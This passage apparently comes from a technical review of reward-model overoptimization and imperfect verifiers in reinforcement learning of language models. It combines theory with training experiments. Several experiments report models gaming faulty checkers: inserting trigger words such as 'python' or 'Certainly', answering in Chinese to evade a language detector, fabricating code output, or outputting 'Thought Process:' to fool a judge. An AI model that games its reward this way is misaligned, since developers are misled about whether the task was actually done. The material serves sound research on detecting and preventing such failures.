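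In the running example, the angle between the two rewards is 116°, so they point in broadly opposite directions. Their correlation under the reference policy is still 0.81, because that policy gives C a weight of only 1%, while the angle weights every output equally. The angle does not determine the regret either. Raising C's proxy reward from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the angle only from 95° to 98°, but it raises the regret from 0 to 1. This is because the possible policies form a triangle with one corner per output. As the proxy's direction turns, its best policy stays at one corner until the direction passes a threshold, then jumps to another.

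The angle can also help decide when to stop. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, any change of policy whose direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy must raise the true reward. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight along the proxy. Once some probabilities reach zero, it must turn and follow the boundary, and a further gain in proxy reward may no longer guarantee a gain in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues develop a stopping method that provably avoids any decline in true reward if the designers know how large the angle can be. The method is cautious because its guarantee covers the worst true reward within that angle. In their tests, it prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

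### Attributes that the proxy omits

Each construction so far uses a specially chosen bad proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which every incomplete proxy fails. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so reducing one attribute always makes room to increase another. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could still reduce it to increase an attribute that the proxy rewards.

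Whether that is disastrous depends on how much the proxy gains for each unit of the omitted attribute given up. Suppose human utility is a + b, the resource limit is exp(a) + exp(b) ≤ 2, the world starts at a = b = 0, and the proxy counts only a. Pushing b down to −10 raises a to just 0.69, so utility falls from 0 to −9.3, and it falls further if b can go lower. If the limit were a + b ≤ 0 instead, lowering b by one unit would allow a to rise by one unit, and utility would stay at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any bound, for every increasing proxy that omits an attribute, exactly when the feasible states above each utility level form a closed and bounded set. Of the two limits above, only the first meets this condition.

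Including every attribute removes only part of the danger. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that increase in all the right attributes but weight them differently from the true utility. In the example with exponentials, a proxy of 100a + b leads to b = −3.9 and a utility of −3.2. They prove that the worst such proxy can lead to a state as bad as the worst one on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. In this example, that state's utility is again −9.3. This result is also a worst case over proxies, whereas the earlier result holds for every proxy that omits attributes, but only in worlds with the assumed trade-offs.

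### Are the worst cases rare?

Most of these theorems prove that bad proxies exist but do not show that training produces them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling their spiked proxy "not particularly natural". They explain that estimating its probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training can produce, which their model does not include.

Even rare errors can still matter, though, because optimization selects for them. Suppose each of a million outputs has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error large enough to rank it above the best output. The probability that at least one of them outranks the best output is 63%. Real reward models generalize between similar outputs, so their errors are not independent, and a policy may need a very long time to find such an output, as C shows.

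Karwowski and colleagues report how often optimizing a proxy ends up lowering the true reward, instead of a worst case. They generated grid worlds, trees and random environments, drew pairs of random reward functions, and mixed each pair in ten proportions to get proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, and learned reward models may well err in less random ways.

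Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also average, over a prior distribution of true rewards and environments. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain if an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes the proxy is to achieve a safe value V†. The answer is at least

(1/p) × KL(V†‖v),

where the KL divergence is between two coin flips with those success probabilities. Here v is roughly the value of maximizing an arbitrary, uninformed reward, and p is the highest average chance with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a proxy learned only from comparisons would need at least that many of them. The authors think that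 realistic requirements are far larger, but their figures for p are rough guesses.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Reward models, however, are meant to generalize from some outcomes to others. An extension of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. In this version p refers to whole groups, which usually makes the bound smaller.

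*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a later paper by the same authors, replaces their earlier measure of loss. They object that regret cannot distinguish a missed improvement from harm. In the running example, a policy with a true reward of 0.75 has a regret of 0.25 but is still better than the reference policy. They instead measure losses on a scale from a baseline, the value if nobody deploys the agent, down to an orthogonal value, that of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In their grid-world example these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the baseline value. They argue against using the worst possible value as the lower end because the usual concern is an agent with an unrelated goal, not a malicious one. They also dropped their earlier reference value, that of maximizing an unrelated reward, because it depends on what such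 an agent could achieve.

Their earlier paper also contains an encouraging theorem. For any limit on the number of bits in a proxy, there is a proxy within that limit and a strength of KL penalty that let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. But this too is an existence result, and it does not show which proxy or penalty a designer should choose.

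## What training experiments show

Testing these predictions requires knowing the true reward of every output. Egashira and colleagues therefore trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and built errors of their own design into the checker. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

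### Delay, plateau and collapse

The table gives accuracy on 500 fresh problems after training. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
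| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The random errors fit the theory best. Both 50% rates have a J of 0.5, and for that value the equation for random errors predicts slower learning toward the same end point. Gaps of up to 13.5 points remained after 500 steps. More steps might have closed them, but it's impossible to tell from these runs because their learning rate shrinks during training.

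Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, the false-negative rate started close to 1, so J was close to zero and the equation would predict almost no learning. But the models could avoid this error. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

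With the near-miss rule, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every response passed, so the four responses to a problem had equal rewards and gave GRPO no learning signal. The width of the tolerance made little difference. Qwen ended at 66.9% when the checker accepted errors of up to 100%, and at 69.2% when it accepted errors of up to 10%.

The two trigger words led to different behavior. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions. Qwen still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it had mainly become less reliable. With "python", the models wrote Python-like code and then made up the code's output. In the theory of random errors, accuracy collapses only if J is negative. J could not be negative here because the checker never rejected a correct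 answer, which made J equal to 1 minus the false-positive rate.

### Ties at the top of the proxy reward

A wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so these checkers create ties for the highest proxy reward. Without a penalty, the starting probabilities determine the outcome of a tie. Suppose C's proxy reward in the running example is 1.0, the same as A's. Training from the reference policy, where A has a probability of 0.30 and C has 0.01, ends at A. If A instead starts at 0.20 and C at 0.30, training ends at C and the true reward falls to zero.

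If the checker accepts C only 80% of the time, C earns 0.8 on average, and training ends at A from either start. Egashira and colleagues ran a similar test and found that training no longer collapsed completely when "python" triggered a false positive only 80% of the time. The Qwen run first declined, then began to recover after about step 100. When "python" triggered a false positive 50% of the time, training went almost as well as with a correct checker.

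The collapse also depends on the path of training. At the KL-penalized optimum, a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones cannot lower accuracy, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all accepted outputs by the same factor. One trigger in a later experiment, the phrase "reason step by", occurred in 12.8% of responses before training. If every problem had this rate and a starting accuracy of 16.2%, a very strong tilt would raise accuracy to at least 0.162/(0.162 + 0.128) ≈ 56%. The run ended at 2%, with the model repeating the instructions from its prompt instead of answering. Those instructions are the same for every problem, so training on each problem probably reinforced the same text, whereas the correct answer changes with the problem.

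### Initial frequency and conditional advantage

To explain why some triggers do more damage than others, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed from the true reward, of the responses that contain it. A positive value means that these responses are better than average. The researchers then did 51 training runs of up to 300 steps, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

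| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | correct solutions with the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | correct solutions with the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | repeats the prompt |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | correct solutions without the phrase |

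Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Those with a negative advantage led to collapse if they were frequent at the start, and otherwise tended to disappear. C becomes rarer early in the running example for a similar reason. The more common correct output gains probability faster.

Frequency times conditional advantage is the covariance between the trigger and the true reward, apart from GRPO's scaling. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy follows this product. It cannot be proportional to the product, though, because training collapsed with "reason step by" (about −0.017) and was nearly normal with "let me verify" (about −0.008), only a twofold difference. All 51 phrases had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment does not cover triggers as rare as C.

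Error rates measured before training can even rank two checkers in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the false-positive rate again rose close to 1 and the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The gradient bias may explain this, because it depends on the slope of the average error, not its size. If a model errs equally often in both directions, shifting all its answers slightly upward does not change the number of false positives under the symmetric rule, so the bias pushes answers upward only under the one-sided rule.

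The spread of the error, as a single number, predicts losses no better. It is 1 for every systematic false-positive rule in the first table, so the general limit on regret is also 1 for all of them, but Qwen's losses compared with clean training range from 16 to 85 points.

The three outcomes recurred with other random seeds, two other training algorithms, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the effect of a trigger can depend on the model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so it trained normally when that word was the trigger. It collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

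### Checkers with natural errors

Natural errors may not each follow one simple rule, as planted errors do. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests existing mathematics checkers by rewriting reference answers, with or without changing their meaning. Gupta and Joshi report its finding that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which resembles the near-miss rule.

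The best-controlled training experiment on natural errors found almost no harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks from the standard MBPP collection. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other about a hundred additional tests per task. Each set had five runs of 400 steps without a KL penalty. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower than in the runs with additional tests, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference.

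Of the 2,821 programs counted as false positives, about 48% were definitely wrong. The rest included correct programs that the additional tests rejected and programs that the audit could not settle. The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Each weak test suite rewards particular wrong programs on a particular task, so there may have been no general trick to learn. That would also explain why performance on held-out tasks suffered so little. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

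Checkers that are themselves language models have produced worse results. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker and reached an average of 55.0% on six benchmarks. Adding an ordinary language model to re-check rejected answers raised this to 57.3%, so the rule-based checker's false negatives had lowered the average by at least 2.3 points. Fine-tuning the second checker made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to exploit it and reached only 55.6% at its best. In later tests, meaningless patterns such as empty characters or garbled text fooled checkers that write out their reasoning, while checkers that give only a verdict resisted them much better.

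Gupta and Joshi collect more extreme cases. In a run by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. Li and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with another judge, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. All ten started from the same policy and used the same judge, so an audit before training could not have identified which five would collapse. These collapses resemble the "python" case, since the same output works for every problem.

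Wrong answer keys cause milder damage. When Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as labels, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. These errors are systematic, but no single phrase or format triggers them.

### When random errors do more than slow learning

Some results contradict the rule that random errors only slow training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, mentioned earlier, comes from the same study.

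How the errors were applied may matter, because every wrong answer to a reversed question earns a higher reward than every correct one. A policy that learned each question separately would learn to get those questions wrong, so Qwen must have generalized from the other questions. Llama may have generalized less well, but the experiment does not show why it collapsed.

Independent errors can do more harm than errors that affect a whole group of responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run when the rewards of up to 15% of groups were reversed, but fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when the rewards of 10% of individual responses were reversed. The paper also reports runs with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates. The best reward reached during training was between 0.87 and 0.91 whenever both rates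 were at most 30%, and 0.78 when both were 50%. These figures are peaks, mostly from one run each, so small differences between them mean little.

The training set-up can also cause errors to lower final performance when they would otherwise only slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi include, found that random errors reduced performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty but without clipping, a standard limit on the size of each policy change. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

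A model can sometimes improve even when J is zero. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that clipping amplifies habits the model already has. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

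This matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model. Few train a policy with more than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models.

### True reward against KL divergence

For learned reward models, researchers usually plot the true reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest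 proxy reward.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning
- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling

In both, the gold reward rises, peaks and falls. According to the formulas, it returns to its starting level at e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak's divergence with reinforcement learning, and at 4 times with best-of-n. The true reward of the tilted policies in the running example falls more steeply. It peaks at a divergence of 0.68 and is back at its starting level at about 1.5, roughly 2.2 times as far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

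Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward declined later and more slowly. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the gold reward never starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, found that the first formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

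Performance often rises at first, but not always. Steady decline is one of the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues distinguish. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning got worse from the first measurements on.

| Step (of 476) | Logged KL | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

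These divergences look too small for such a decline. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0073 over whole responses can change accuracy by at most 0.06. The logged value is therefore probably an average per token and, if so, can't be compared with the values of Gao and colleagues. Chance may also play a part, because these accuracies come from only 84 questions. The overall decline is clear, however, because training lowered accuracy by 0.43 on a separate set of 320 questions. Answers to those questions also became 86 words longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

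### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons lead to higher gold rewards, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in average true reward is at most

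σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit has two parts. The first is that a policy with divergence K can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log N). Aouad and colleagues construct data sets and proxies that reach the limit up to a constant factor.

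Because of the logarithm, the data limit rises slowly as data is added. If p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They measured the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve through best-of-n sampling or tilting. A linear function of √(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation in that reward. Linear functions of M or √M fitted much worse, but a linear function of log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the √(log M) and log M fits were indistinguishable.

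The law describes estimation error, which shrinks with more data. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the proxy is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons. Its average error is zero for every policy that uses only those comparisons, so optimizing harder can never lower the expected true reward. The theory therefore predicts that the gain levels off, and it does not account for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

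An error that unlimited data would not remove changes the result. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus a fixed, independent normal error with variance τ². Spending a KL budget of K on this proxy raises the true reward by

σ² √(2K) / √(σ² + τ²).

If τ = σ, the gain is 29% smaller at every budget, no matter how many comparisons the developers collect. An error like C's can even lower the true reward.

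The experiments could hardly reveal such errors because the labels came from the gold model, so they contained none of the shared rater biases or mixed populations that distort human data. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to choose where to stop, which developers cannot do when they cannot observe the true reward. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so the law still needs to be tested with policy training.

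### More accurate judges, worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) trained policies using language models as judges of creative writing. It used online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and an update makes that story more likely relative to the other. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories.

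On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in the gold model's ratings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about two in three on the usual scale. After the peak, ratings fell by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with verdict-only judges. Even among versions of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

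These results agree with the theory that accuracy on a fixed set of outputs does not determine how good the trained policy is. They don't show that reasoning was the cause, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge by different methods. Two other findings don't fit a fixed rule about KL or policy size. With a verdict-only judge, the weakest penalty they tried gave the highest gold rating, so those runs were probably still on the rising part of the curve. With a reasoning judge, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320, whereas policy size made little difference to the peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

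The gold model may favor one side. It is a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the others. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this is weak evidence of its reliability on stories from a policy trained to be rated highly by a judge. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of them. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line.

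## What moves the end point and what only changes the speed

Without a penalty, training ends at the output with the highest proxy reward. With a KL penalty, it ends at the reference policy reweighted by exp(r̂/β). An intervention can therefore move the end point only by changing the proxy reward, the penalty or the reference policy. (Stopping early avoids the end point rather than moving it.)

Step size and batch size affect only how fast a run reaches its end point and how noisy its path is. In the running example without a penalty, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 means that C takes over after about 310,000 steps instead of about 31,000. A longer run has more time to reach that point. A larger batch makes each step follow the expected proxy gradient more closely, and that gradient eventually leads to C.

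More computation can fail to close the accuracy gap caused by verifier errors, even when those errors are random. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with artificial verifier errors, and varied the number of responses per prompt. Training with errors still gave lower accuracy than training without them as that number grew. One possible reason is that extra responses average out noise but don't strengthen the expected gradient, which the errors weaken, so only more training steps could compensate.

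### Averaging several reward models

Suppose reward model i gives output y the reward r(y) + s(y) + u_i(y). All models share the error s, while the errors u_i are independent, with mean zero and variance τ². The average of n models then has the error

s(y) + (1/n) Σ_i u_i(y),

and its second part has variance τ²/n. Four models halve the typical size of the independent part, but no number of models changes s.

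In the running example, suppose every model rates A and B correctly, and the independent error on C is normal with standard deviation 0.7. The table gives the probability that C's average reward exceeds A's.

| Shared error on C | One model | Average of 5 | Average of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 74% | 92% |

In the second row, the shared error is enough to rank C first. A single model may still rank A first because of its own random error, which averaging removes.

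*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for penalized training. As the ensemble size n grows, the true reward at the optimum for the averaged model approaches the true reward at the optimum for the mean reward r + s, at a rate of 1/√n. The constant in the proof can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1.2 and β = 0.1 that is about 3 × 10^11, so the theorem gives the direction of the effect but can't be used to choose an ensemble size.

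*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares the average with two more cautious rules: taking the lowest reward, and subtracting a multiple of the variance between models from the average. If four models rate C at 0 and a fifth rates it at 6, the average is 1.2 and C wins, while the lowest reward is 0 and A wins. Taking the lowest reward works as long as at least one model does not overrate the output, so it also fails when all the models share the error.

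In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much error reward models share. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but disagreed on the outputs of trained policies, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. When a single reward model selected the best of several summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the untrained policy's in 85.3% of cases. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

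Some errors survived even in the more diverse ensembles. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Penalizing disagreement between the models does not prevent these errors, because the models all score lists and long summaries higher.

Later work found the same limit with language models as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), rewards from several evaluators rose more smoothly than rewards from one, but the policy's true accuracy still fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation κ, n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)κ) independent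 ones. For nine judges to be equivalent to two, κ must be about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only 2.3.

### Mixing in correct rewards

Suppose a trusted checker supplies the true reward for a random fraction q of the outputs and the proxy scores the rest. The average reward for y is then

q r(y) + (1 − q) r̂(y) = r(y) + (1 − q) e(y),

so the error shrinks by the factor 1 − q. In the running example, C earns 1.2(1 − q) on average and A earns 1. Without a penalty, A therefore wins if q is above 1/6. A smaller fraction only buys time: q = 0.1 postpones C's takeover from 3,100 to about 19,000 units of training time. With a KL penalty there is no such threshold. At β = 0.1, the same q = 0.1 raises the true reward at the optimum from 0.796 to 0.918.

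Egashira and colleagues tested a related scheme on their arithmetic task, using a correct checker for some training steps and a faulty one for the rest. Using the correct checker for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. For the error that caused collapse, this only slowed the collapse, but using the correct checker for half the steps prevented it. In most cases the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1, because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

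The formula predicts a more favorable outcome, in which any q above zero should eventually be enough. This is because these checkers give a correct answer a reward of 1 at every step, while a wrong answer with the trigger earns 1 − q on average.

The difference arises partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of a reward gap. Suppose only A and C remain in the running example and the groups are large. On correct steps, A's reward is 1 higher than C's and the standard deviation is √(π_A π_C). On proxy steps, C's reward is 0.2 higher than A's and the standard deviation is 0.2√(π_A π_C). After the division, both gaps equal 1/√(π_A π_C), so the two kinds of step push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, and A wins only if more than half of the steps are correct. Averaging the two rewards for each response before normalizing would restore the threshold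 of 1/6.

In the arithmetic experiments, a more important factor is that groups with equal rewards produce no gradient. On a plateau, steps with the faulty checker do almost nothing, so the rare steps with the correct checker determine the direction. After accuracy collapses to 2%, only about 8% of groups of four contain a correct answer, so most groups produce no gradient even with the correct checker. This probably explains why these rare steps could not reverse the collapse.

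Which rewards developers correct also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the policy's own majority answer served as the label. Using true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random. Correcting the labels on some problems leaves the errors on all the others unchanged, so it helps on those others only if the policy generalizes.

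### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, replacing each verdict v (0 or 1) with (v − ρ⁺)/J recovers the true reward on average. The average verdict is ρ⁺ + Jr, so the corrected average is r. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the backward correction. The paper's forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. For example, weighting accepted answers by ρ⁻ and rejected ones by ρ⁻ − 1 gives correct answers an average weight of 0 and wrong answers an average weight of −J. The expected gradient then has the right direction, and the unknown ρ⁺ affects only its length.

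Without a KL penalty, correcting the reward for random errors works like a larger step size, so it changes only the speed. With a KL penalty, the correction also moves the end point, because uncorrected random errors have the same effect as raising β to β/J. If these errors halved the true reward differences in the running example (J = 0.5), training at β = 0.1 would have the same optimum as error-free training at β = 0.2, and the true reward would be 0.905 instead of 0.984. Correcting the reward would restore 0.984, and so would halving β to 0.05.

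In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that random errors in the verdicts also lower the final accuracy of GRPO with a KL penalty. With β = 1 and a starting accuracy of 20%, their recursion gives a final accuracy of about 68% with perfect verdicts and about 50% with ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2.

The backward correction subtracts a constant from the rewards and divides by a positive number, and GRPO's normalization cancels both steps. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division by the standard deviation, a variant called Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. The table gives some of their results for Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics.

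| Model and source of errors | J | Without errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, artificial | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, artificial | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, artificial | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | – | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Removing bias cannot explain the third row, since even a perfect correction would only reproduce the gradient of training without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Chance may also contribute. In two other runs, they combined the backward correction with GRPO's usual normalization, which they argue should change nothing. Accuracy still fell by 3.65 points in one run and rose by 0.76 in the other.

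All of these corrections require outputs of the same correctness to have the same error rates. The backward formula applies one increasing function to all rewards, so it cannot change their order, and C stays above A. Correcting C's reward would mean subtracting e(C), which requires knowing C's true reward.

Gupta and Joshi's evidence mostly fits this. When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. Those errors depend on the output, but they never give a wrong answer the highest reward. When the labels were the model's own wrong answers, the correction failed even with the exact error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

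### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

Developers can also label the trained policy's outputs, refit the reward model and continue training. The proxy then depends on the policy. Let F(π) be the reward model that results from labels on the outputs of π, and let O(r̂) be the policy at which training on r̂ ends. Retraining can settle only at a pair with

r̂ = F(π) and π = O(r̂).

At such a fixed point, the policy is optimal for the reward model, and fitting a reward model to labels on the policy's outputs gives the same reward model again. The intended optimum, O(r), may be a different policy.

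Retraining may also fail to settle at all, because the parameters can circle once the reward error changes with the policy.

Suppose the reward model's initial guess of 1.2 for C in the running example counts as much as 10 labels, and each round adds 1,000 accurate labels on the current policy's outputs. If the developers use only the newest labels, C's proxy reward becomes 1.2/(1 + 100π_C). With β = 0.1, the outcome depends on how they retrain.

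| Procedure | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.191 | 0.796 |
| Full training each round, newest labels only | alternates between 0.191 and 0.000003 | alternates between 0.796 and 0.984 |
| Small policy steps, newest labels only | 0.0048 | 0.979 |
| Full training each round, all labels kept | 0.000003 | 0.984 |

In the second row, the policy stops producing C after the first refit. The next batch of labels then contains no C, so C's proxy reward returns to the guess of 1.2. The third row shows the fixed point when the reward is refit on only the newest labels. There, C keeps a proxy reward of 0.81 because the policy produces too few examples of C to correct it fully. Keeping all labels brings the policy almost exactly to the intended optimum.

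Labeling the policy's own outputs exposes overrated outputs, since training makes those common, but it can miss underrated ones. Suppose there is no penalty, and the proxy rates A at 0.5 and the other two outputs correctly. Training ends at B, and new labels on B confirm its reward of 0.6. This is a fixed point where the reward model makes no error on any output the policy produces, yet the regret is 0.4. Biases that raters share also survive retraining, because the new labels contain them too.

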